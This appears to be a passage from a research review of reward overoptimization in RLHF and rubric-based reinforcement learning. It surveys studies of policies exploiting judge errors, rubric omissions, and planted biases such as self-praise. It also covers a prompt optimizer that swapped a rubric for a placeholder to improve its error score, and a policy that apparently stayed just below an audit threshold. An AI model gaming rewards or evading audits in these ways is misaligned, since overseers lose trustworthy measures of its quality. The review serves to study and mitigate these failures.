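- In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a criterion as the whole. For example, an answer might list two symptoms when the criterion asked for three.
- In 34.6%, it credited something that the answer never stated, such as a reason that a reader could guess from the context.
- In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

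The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policies seem to have exploited the same weaknesses more often rather than finding new ones. In medicine, the share of rejected criteria rose similarly for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies mentioned earlier, by about 25 percentage points from about 39%.

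The panel may miss errors it shares with the training judges. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. The panel is therefore a good check on GPT-4o-mini but a weaker one on GPT-OSS-120B. Each setting had only one training run.

Experiments that check results without relying on another model also confirm that the judge's quality matters. In *SeekJudge* (2026), agents were trained to operate a computer, and a program checked whether they completed each task. Under one judge, the pass rate rose by 30.1 percentage points, but the program confirmed only 5.1 of them. Under the paper's own judge, the program confirmed 9.5 of 13.7 points. A third, stricter judge left only 2.9 points unconfirmed, but true performance rose by just 5.0 points, so a score with little inflation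 does not guarantee more learning. On math problems with known answers, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found that policies got fewer wrong answers past more accurate judges.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for omissions by having the three panel models compare the original medical policy with the version trained under the strong judge. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged the answers without them. The same models made both comparisons, so a weaker judge in one of them can't explain the reversal.

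Without the rubrics, the panel rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training improved completeness, which the rubrics mostly measured. Criteria that required something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria against errors and other undesirable content carried 8.6%. The trained policy met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on the criteria against undesirable content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became nearly three times as long.

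This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric's author can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not every way that an answer can mislead or wander off topic. In the nosebleed example, each extra statement may meet another criterion, and it lowers the reward only if the rubric forbids it. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports the same growth in length in a model trained to write research plans. The researchers strictly limited the length of the final plan but let the model reason at any length beforehand.

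However, the judgments made without rubrics weren't neutral either, because the panel was instructed to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. As the trained policy met more presence criteria, its answers contained more claims, including more false ones, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. A patient who wants thorough information might therefore like the longer answers more than the panel did, but no doctors or patients compared them.

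The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench questions. Among the questions where a majority of the panel picked a winner both with and without the rubric, the panel preferred the original policy on 57% when judging without the rubric.

The strong judge reduced the damage. When GPT-5.4 rated responses without rubrics, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science the drops were 1.65 and 0.31. A better judge therefore helps, but even one that made no errors would keep rewarding extra material if the rubric did not penalize it.

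Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to detect, without another judge, when training stops helping. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and calculate how much less likely the policy is to write those answers without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's rubric score at 0.91 or higher and peaked within 100 steps of it. But the measure can't reveal what the rubric omits, because the rubric defines the target. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end, although the panel preferred the original policy when judging without the rubric.

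### Repairing the rubric

If omissions cause part of the problem, filling them in should make a rubric more robust. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares original and revised rubrics in long training runs on health and finance questions. Policies trained on the original rubrics, or on rubrics revised with a single pair of answers, peaked early, then declined rapidly. Revising the rubrics with several varied, excellent answers delayed the decline. Excellent answers help because they show what separates the best answers from good ones, and optimization pushes a policy toward the top of the quality range, where that distinction matters.

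*Rubric Armor* instead tests and revises the rubric before training begins. One model writes an answer that passes every criterion but has a serious defect, and another revises the rubric to catch that defect, for up to seven rounds. On pairs where one answer was known to be better, the revised rubrics picked that answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Reinforcement learning with the revised rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric-writing methods.

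Automatic revision of rubrics needs its own safeguards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference scores. The system once replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, and the evaluation software filled in a default score of 3 out of 5. Because this lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, the system kept the placeholder as an improvement.

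### A rise and fall on unfamiliar questions

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how well rubric training carries over to other questions and criteria. They trained Qwen3 policies on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the policies answered questions from HealthBench-Hard or ResearchQA, and both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. The gold judge cost 20 times as much per token, which made it too expensive to grade every answer during training.

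The results resembled the original reward-model curves. When an eight-billion-parameter policy was trained on medicine, its gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. GPT-4o-mini's score for the policy's test answers kept rising, reaching 72%, and the gap between the two judges' scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In science, the gold score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600.

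The gold judge may have underrated unusual answers, but the decline seems real, because late in training the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. Every science answer had also reached the length limit, so some of the decline may come from answers being cut off.

The science decline was much steeper than in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, where the panel's science score under the same weak judge stayed nearly level after its peak. The studies used different policies and settings, but the test questions may explain part of the difference. Mahmoud and colleagues mainly tested on new questions from the same collection of rubrics, while Yang, Guo and colleagues used criteria from other sources. A policy that has learned to satisfy one collection's usual criteria may do worse on another collection.

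### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues blame part of the decline on generic criteria that recur across many rubrics, such as "well-organized". A policy can learn to satisfy that criterion by opening every answer with a bulleted list, whatever the answer contains.

Their remedy, rubric dropout, leaves out a random subset of the criteria when calculating each reward. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and all 16 must be scored on the same criteria because GRPO learns by comparing them. The next time the prompt appears, the software draws a new subset. At least three criteria remain each time.

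A short calculation shows what this changes. For one answer, let δₖ be its verdict on criterion k (1 or 0) minus the average verdict for the group, and let wₖ be the criterion's weight. With the full rubric, the answer's advantage over its group is proportional to u = Σ wₖδₖ. If dropout removes each criterion independently with probability f, then

average of u = (1 − f) Σ wₖδₖ

variance of u = f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²

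Suppose that one answer leads its group by 1 point on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.1 points on each of ten criteria. With f = 0.5, both keep an average advantage of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first answer and only 0.16 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a single trick much noisier than the reward for broad improvement.

On average, the trick still earns the same reward relative to other improvements. A template that satisfies "well-organized" also still earns reward on about half of the prompts at every step. The calculation suggests that dropout should slow this kind of exploitation but not stop it, and the researchers offer the calculation only as motivation.

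The table shows the average gold score between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy parameters | Medicine: none, 30%, 50% dropped | Science: none, 30%, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2%, 29.2%, 30.1% | 50.4%, 56.8%, 57.4% |
| 4 billion | 23.2%, 23.9%, 26.2% | 41.6%, 47.0%, 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3%, 18.0%, 16.3% | 34.4%, 36.8%, 37.8% |

Dropout raised late scores by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The peaks barely changed, so most of the benefit came from a smaller decline afterward. For the largest science policy, scores fell 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping near the peak would have preserved far more of the gain.

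The medical gains are uncertain because nearly every setting had only one run. Only the four-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria dropped was repeated. One run scored 26.2%, which gives the 3-point gain in the table, but the repeat scored 23.1%, no better than training without dropout. The science gains are more convincing because every policy size improved at both dropout rates.

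Dropping too many criteria also hurts performance. With 60% removed, the largest medical policy scored 27.7%, slightly below ordinary training. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated a group's answers did worse still, at 27.0%. The extra weight may have increased the pressure on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

Ordinary dropout is also less effective when a rubric contains redundant criteria. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, so the whole requirement disappears half the time. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the reported comparisons. The 2.8-point difference comes from the medical setting with repeated runs, and it falls to less than 1 point when both runs of each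 method are averaged.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known bias. One judge scored each answer against its rubric, and a second judge added half a point if the answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on the total and recorded the two scores separately.

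They tested each feature on two datasets, one of instruction-following tasks and one of health questions. In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and its total reward kept rising while the rubric score fell or leveled off. The policy did not learn to exploit the blessing on instruction tasks or the format on health questions, perhaps because it rarely wrote such answers in the first place.

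| Training data | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |

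An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps. Exploitation generally began earlier when the ratio was higher. A plausible reason is that training on the rubric also reinforces whatever features good answers happen to have, so the policy produces those features more often and receives the bonus. The pattern rests on only six runs, and the features also differ in how often they appear at the start.

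Once exploitation began, the feature became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps in five of the six runs. The exception was the format on instruction tasks, which the policy produced only 66% of the time even when directly asked for it.

Policies trained without a planted bonus scored 33.3 on the instruction test and 47.4 on the health test, and every exploited bonus lowered the score. Self-praise took longest to appear on both datasets but led to the lowest scores, well below the untrained policy's 31.7 and 42.8. With the other two bonuses on the health data, the policies still scored above the untrained one, so training with a biased judge can improve a policy even while the policy exploits the bias.

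The researchers also built an agent that looks for the start of exploitation in training logs, without seeing the separate parts of the reward. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average. Each run had only one planted bias, so ordinary judges with many overlapping biases would be a harder test.

### From rubrics to a general constitution

The medical rubrics in *Rubric Dropout* averaged about 30 criteria, most of them specific to one question. A constitution's principles are broader, which could make it either more or less robust than these rubrics.

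Judge errors should carry over from rubrics to constitutions and may become more common, because deciding whether an answer is honest or good for humanity takes more interpretation than checking whether it names three symptoms. Repetition is also a greater problem, since a habit that satisfies a general principle can earn reward on every prompt. The reassurances in Bai and colleagues' overtrained policies fit this description. Bai and colleagues chose principles at random, which resembles rubric dropout, but they stopped once they had fitted the preference model, so the policy was still trained against a fixed reward function.

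Omissions may be less of a problem for a constitution than for a rubric, because a principle of honesty covers false claims that no rubric author thought to list. When the panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' study judged answers on general qualities such as relevance and correctness, it found faults that the rubrics had missed. But no policy had been trained against those general judgments, and a policy rewarded on them might learn to exploit them too.

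In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested a constitution that asked only for what is best for humanity. They used it to label comparisons, fitted a preference model to the labels and trained a 175-billion-parameter assistant against that model. People who talked with the assistant found it almost as harmless as one trained on more detailed principles. It also expressed less desire for power or survival than an assistant trained on the usual constitution. Detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms. Kundu and colleagues also caution that such a short constitution leaves important questions of value to a model whose reasoning is opaque.

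In a more recent experiment, *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave the whole constitution to a judge. They wrote constitutions with five rules, including honesty, avoiding harm, and preferring certain cheeses and American companies. They first taught the rules to a 20-billion-parameter model through synthetic documents and example answers, then ran 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked answers against the constitution.

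Afterward the models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, and their scores on science questions and instruction following stayed close to the original model's. The models lied less after the documents and examples, but their rate of lying returned close to its original level after reinforcement learning. In simulated workplace tasks, two of the three versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model.

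A judge can easily check whether an answer picks the right cheese, but may be unable to detect whether the model believes what it says. That could explain why the preferences improved and honesty didn't, although the math, coding and chat prompts also used in training may have affected the result. Sixty steps are also too few to show a late decline, since the gold score in Yang, Guo and colleagues' medical run peaked near step 240. A closer test would be to train a model on a general constitution for several hundred steps and have people, or a judge that never sees the constitution, rate its answers throughout.

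## Ways to make a reward signal hold up longer

A better reward signal can let true reward keep rising under more optimization, raise its peak, or only slow its decline after the peak. A slower decline helps little if a developer already knows when to stop optimizing. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, more preference data raised the peak, while rubric dropout mostly slowed the decline. Chi-squared penalties and pessimistic selection leave the score unchanged and limit how strongly it is optimized. Developers can also change the score itself by combining several reward models, collecting new labels as the policy changes, having a better judge check some outputs, or building an allowance for error into the reward.

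### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models that all score the same output. If the models make different mistakes, an inflated score from one stands out against the rest. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, which is the scores' variance times a weight λ. The table applies each rule to three invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

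| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and scored correctly | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mediocre, overrated by one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mediocre, overrated by all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Of the three rules, only the mean ranks the second answer above the good one. All three fail on the third answer because the models all make the same mistake.

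Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In the more realistic version, a quarter of the labels were wrong. With up to 12,500 samples per prompt (8.4 nats), gold reward never fell when samples were selected by the ensemble's minimum score or by a score that penalized disagreement. It did fall when samples were selected by the mean score and the labels were noisy. The final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to 75% higher when they were noisy. These figures compare final rewards, so they include both any increase in peak reward and the decline that the ensemble prevented.

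Over 3,000 steps of PPO, taking the minimum reward across an ensemble of reward models, or penalizing disagreement among them, reduced the fall in gold reward but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped the fall without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to stop the fall, and this stronger penalty considerably lowered the gold reward achieved.

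### Why the models make the same mistakes

Preference data determine a reward model's scores only on outputs like those in the data. On unfamiliar outputs, the score depends heavily on the features that the underlying language model learned in pretraining. Reward models built on the same language model therefore tend to extrapolate in the same way, even if they were trained on the comparisons in a different order.

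In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then turned each into five reward models per task. For a given task and size, all 25 reward models had nearly the same held-out accuracy. But when one of them selected a response in best-of-n sampling, reward models from other pretraining runs scored that response much lower than those from the same run did. This gap persisted in the larger models.

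Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds did better than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, and both did better than single reward models. Taking the minimum of the members' scores did worse than the other ways of combining them. Policies still exploited even the more varied ensembles, because different pretraining seeds can't remove an error that every member learns from the same comparisons. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused stock answer formats.

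A short calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose each reward model's error has variance 1, and the errors of any two models have correlation c. The error in the average of m models then has variance

c + (1 − c)/m

Averaging five reward models with independent errors cuts the error variance to 0.2 times that of a single model. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, five models cut it only to 0.84, and no number of models can bring it below 0.8. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that when a policy is trained on the average of n reward models, its true reward falls short of what training on the true reward would give by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n. Their proof assumes that the models are independent and that each is correct on average, so it doesn't cover models that share errors.

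### Later tests of ensembles

Ensembles have had mixed results in later work. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a low-compute version with three output layers on one shared network. Over 15 passes of PPO, it reduced overoptimization compared with a single reward model, even though its members share nearly all their parameters.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet found no such benefit when they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy without a KL penalty. Gold reward peaked at 0.94 above its starting level with an averaged ensemble and at 1.00 with an ensemble with a disagreement penalty, compared with 1.20 for PPO on a single reward model. The ensembles peaked later than PPO, at 33 and 36 nats rather than 27. GRPO, also with a single reward model, peaked later and higher than either ensemble.

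Combining reward models from different families should reduce shared errors further. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen policy on the lower of the scores from a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy. Compared with training on the Qwen proxy alone, this reduced the unbacked share of the proxy gain from 41% to 22% and slightly raised the final gold reward. But two judge models from a third family, Gemma 4, preferred the final policy to the starting policy on 61.4% of prompts, down from 66.6%.

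The judged decline is uncertain because the ensemble's only two runs differed widely. Length may explain part of the decline, since answers grew to an average of 728 tokens, compared with 424 under the Qwen proxy. Both proxies rewarded length more than the gold models did, and taking the lower of their scores cannot remove an error they share. But a direct length penalty cut answers to 152 tokens and lowered the win rate to 60.4%, so excess length was not the only problem.

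### New labels between rounds of training

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from those the reward model was trained on. Developers can stop training the policy, collect comparisons of its current outputs, fit a new reward model and train the policy again.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement learning formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose a developer divides a total distance d into k rounds of length d/k, with a new reward model for each. If every round begins again at the start of the same curve, it gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

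R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

This is βd log k more than a single round gains over the same distance. With the earlier illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, one round peaks at a gain of 1.79 when d is about 4.5. Over that distance, two rounds would gain 3.04 and four rounds 4.28. If each round instead ran to its own peak, the total distance and gain would both be k times those of a single round at its peak. New labels would not recover any reduction in α caused by random noise in the proxy.

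The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that α and β stay the same in every round, although each new reward model scores a policy that has already improved. The second is that distances (square roots of KL divergence) add up, so that four rounds of about 1.25 nats each end 20 nats from the original policy. Gao and colleagues infer the second assumption from the roughly quadratic growth of KL divergence during training.

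The formula cannot hold for every k. Log k has no upper limit, so enough tiny rounds would produce any amount of gold reward within a fixed distance. This happens because the reinforcement learning curve has infinite slope at its starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that the estimate must fail beyond some number of rounds, but they do not establish how short a round can be.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters, using proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled new answers to 1,000 prompts, and then they trained the policy for 6,000 steps of PPO. They varied how to reuse old labels, how to combine old reward models and where to restart the policy.

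Pooling the labels from every round and restarting from the original policy each time worked best. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and ended below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergence and was also higher at lower divergences, so new labels both raised the attainable reward and slowed the decline. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every approach.

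Pooling also gave the later reward models more data, which helps on its own. The first had only 1,000 comparisons, while Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 to do much better than guessing. But when Wolf and colleagues kept the amount of training data constant from round to round, the fourth round still improved considerably on the first, though less than with pooled labels. Labels on the current policy's outputs therefore helped even when they didn't increase the amount of data.

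The flattening is consistent with the formula: in the example above, a second round adds 1.24, a third 0.73 and a fourth 0.52. The results on restarting the policy fit the formula less well. The formula describes a policy that continues from where the last round ended, but this option performed worst, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. In the best option, the policy returns to its starting point each round, so the distances never add up and all of the benefit comes from the better reward model.

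Wolf and colleagues trained well past the peak in the first round, so this is not a fair test of short rounds. By the end of that round, the policy's outputs had lost much of their variety, and later rounds couldn't restore it. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy worked better, but the runs that had overoptimized most still did not recover. A developer who wants to continue from the last policy should therefore stop each round early.

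Reusing old reward models added little. With the smaller proxies, averaging the reward models from all rounds worked no better than using the latest one. By the fourth round, averaging the larger proxies or taking their minimum worked almost as well as pooling the labels.

### Occasional checks by a better judge

If a better judge is too expensive to score every answer, a developer can have it check some of them during training. Wang and colleagues tested such audits on their Qwen policy and Qwen proxy, using the gold models as the better judge. They audited each answer with probability p. An unaudited answer received the proxy reward as usual, while an audited one received

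gold reward − F × max(0, U − τ)

U is the proxy reward minus the gold reward, so it measures how much the proxy overrated the answer. The tolerance τ is set so that 90% of the starting policies' answers have a U below it, and F sets the size of the penalty when U exceeds τ.

The researchers kept the expected fine constant by holding p × F at 1. Depending on the setting, an answer one point over the tolerance had a 2% chance of losing 50 points, a 5% chance of losing 20, or a 20% chance of losing 5. The average loss is one point in each case, so a classic economic theory of crime and punishment predicts equal deterrence. Because the gold reward was now part of the training signal, the researchers measured quality mainly by how often the two Gemma judges preferred the policy after 600 training steps to the starting policy.

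| Condition | Answers audited | Win rate | Unbacked share of proxy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 66.6% | 41% |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 68.0% | 37% |
| Rare audits, large fines | 2% | 67.2% | 20% |
| Medium | 5% | 70.9% | 21% |
| Frequent audits, small fines | 20% | 71.4% | 11% |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 73.1% | 5% |
| Gold reward on every answer | 100% | 75.7% | Below zero |

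Each tenfold increase in audit frequency raised the win rate by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5) when the expected fine was held constant. That estimate comes from only three audit rates, and nearly all of the rise came between the 2% and 5% rates. Rare audits halved the unbacked share but hardly improved the answers.

More frequent audits probably help mainly by making the training signal less noisy. For an answer one point over the tolerance, the fine has a standard deviation of 7 points at the 2% audit rate and 2 points at the 20% rate. When audits are rare, a few heavily fined answers dominate an update, and most of the others that deserved a fine don't receive one. More frequent audits also add more gold reward to training, but this seems to explain less of the benefit. At the 5% rate, audits without fines added 1.4 points to the win rate, while audits with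 fines added 4.3.

Targeted audits checked an answer whenever the Qwen proxy scored it above the Llama proxy by more than a fixed threshold. The researchers set the threshold to flag 5% of the starting policy's answers, but the policy drifted toward answers the proxies disagreed on, and the share audited rose to 8.2%. Per audit, targeting was no more effective than choosing answers at random.

A policy could also learn to stay just below a fixed audit threshold. Economists look for tax evasion by checking whether unusually many people report incomes just below a cutoff. Wang and colleagues applied the same test to the disagreement between the two proxies. They found 3.7% more answers just below the audit threshold than a smooth curve would predict, against 0.1% under random audits. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, so this is only weak evidence that the policy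 learned to stay under the threshold. Any avoidance was small, because the overall audit rate rose.

Audits raised the quality of the final policy in these runs, but gold reward barely fell even without them, so the experiment doesn't show whether audits can prevent a steep decline. Audits also can't correct errors that the better judge shares with the proxy.

### Allowing for error in the reward

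An ordinary reward model computes its score from thousands of internal features, many of which may only happen to accompany good answers. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to make the model depend on fewer of them. For each answer, their model estimates a list of factors θ, and it multiplies them by a list of weights Φ that is the same for all answers:

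r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

No factor or weight can be negative. The model treats them as uncertain and starts by assuming that most are close to zero. Training balances how well the scores explain people's choices against how far the factors and weights depart from that assumption. A factor that is active in both good and bad answers should end up with a weight near zero.

On a test set where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length was 0.49 for an ordinary reward model and 0.12 for the new model. In a best-of-n test, optimization exploited the ordinary reward model as KL divergence grew, while the new model's scores continued to track gold reward.

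The reinforcement learning test was lighter, with a single pass of PPO over 20,000 prompts. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers from the trained policy and the original Llama model. On average, they preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the original 31%. The experts did not compare the trained policy with one trained on an ordinary reward model, so the result shows that training helped but not that the new reward model was the reason.

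The paper also reports average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 percentage points for two policies across eight benchmarks, but the individual scores it lists imply average gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points. Most of the 7.5-point gain comes from a single trivia test, where the score rose from 33% to 72%. It is unclear whether the method moves the peak in gold reward, because gold reward was not measured over a long training run.

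Wang, Liu and Blanchet keep the ordinary reward model and change how training uses its scores. Their method is distributionally robust, meaning that it accounts for every true reward within some distance of the proxy, assuming that the proxy's errors on each prompt add up to at most δ over all possible answers. They train the policy to minimize its worst-case regret over these true rewards, whereas the standard robust approach maximizes the worst-case reward. Regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the best reward that any policy could have earned under the same true reward.

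Suppose a prompt has three answers with proxy scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, and δ is 1. Ordinary optimization always gives the first answer. If the second is really worth 2.5, the regret is 0.5. The standard robust approach gives the first and second answers half the time each, although the proxy scores the first higher. Minimizing worst-case regret gives the first answer 75% of the time and the second 25%. The regret is then 0.375 whether the second answer is really worth 2.5 or the first is really worth 3.

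Nobody can list every possible answer to a real prompt, so the algorithm approximates this rule by adding a bonus to the rewards in GRPO. The bonus favors high-scoring answers that the policy does not yet give often enough to guard against errors in their scores. In the full version, δ grows with the KL divergence from the original policy, since the reward model is probably less accurate farther from that policy.

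The researchers prove that their rule earns at least as much true reward as the standard robust one if the proxy ranks every answer correctly. That condition assumes away the main danger. If the ranking were correct, always giving the top-scoring answer would be better still. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiment, which measured the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, averaged over five runs:

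| Training method | Peak gain in gold reward | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| GRPO with the standard robust approach | 0.79 | 33 |
| Regret, simpler version | 1.17 | 29 |
| Regret, full version | 1.43 | 32 |

With the same proxy, the full version raised peak gold reward by 13% over ordinary GRPO. It reached that peak at a lower divergence, so it did not extend the range over which optimization was safe, and gold reward could still decline after the peak. The simpler version did slightly worse than PPO, so the advantage also depends on the details of the method. The researchers chose the method's settings with the help of a stronger reward model, and a developer without one might not find settings that work as well.
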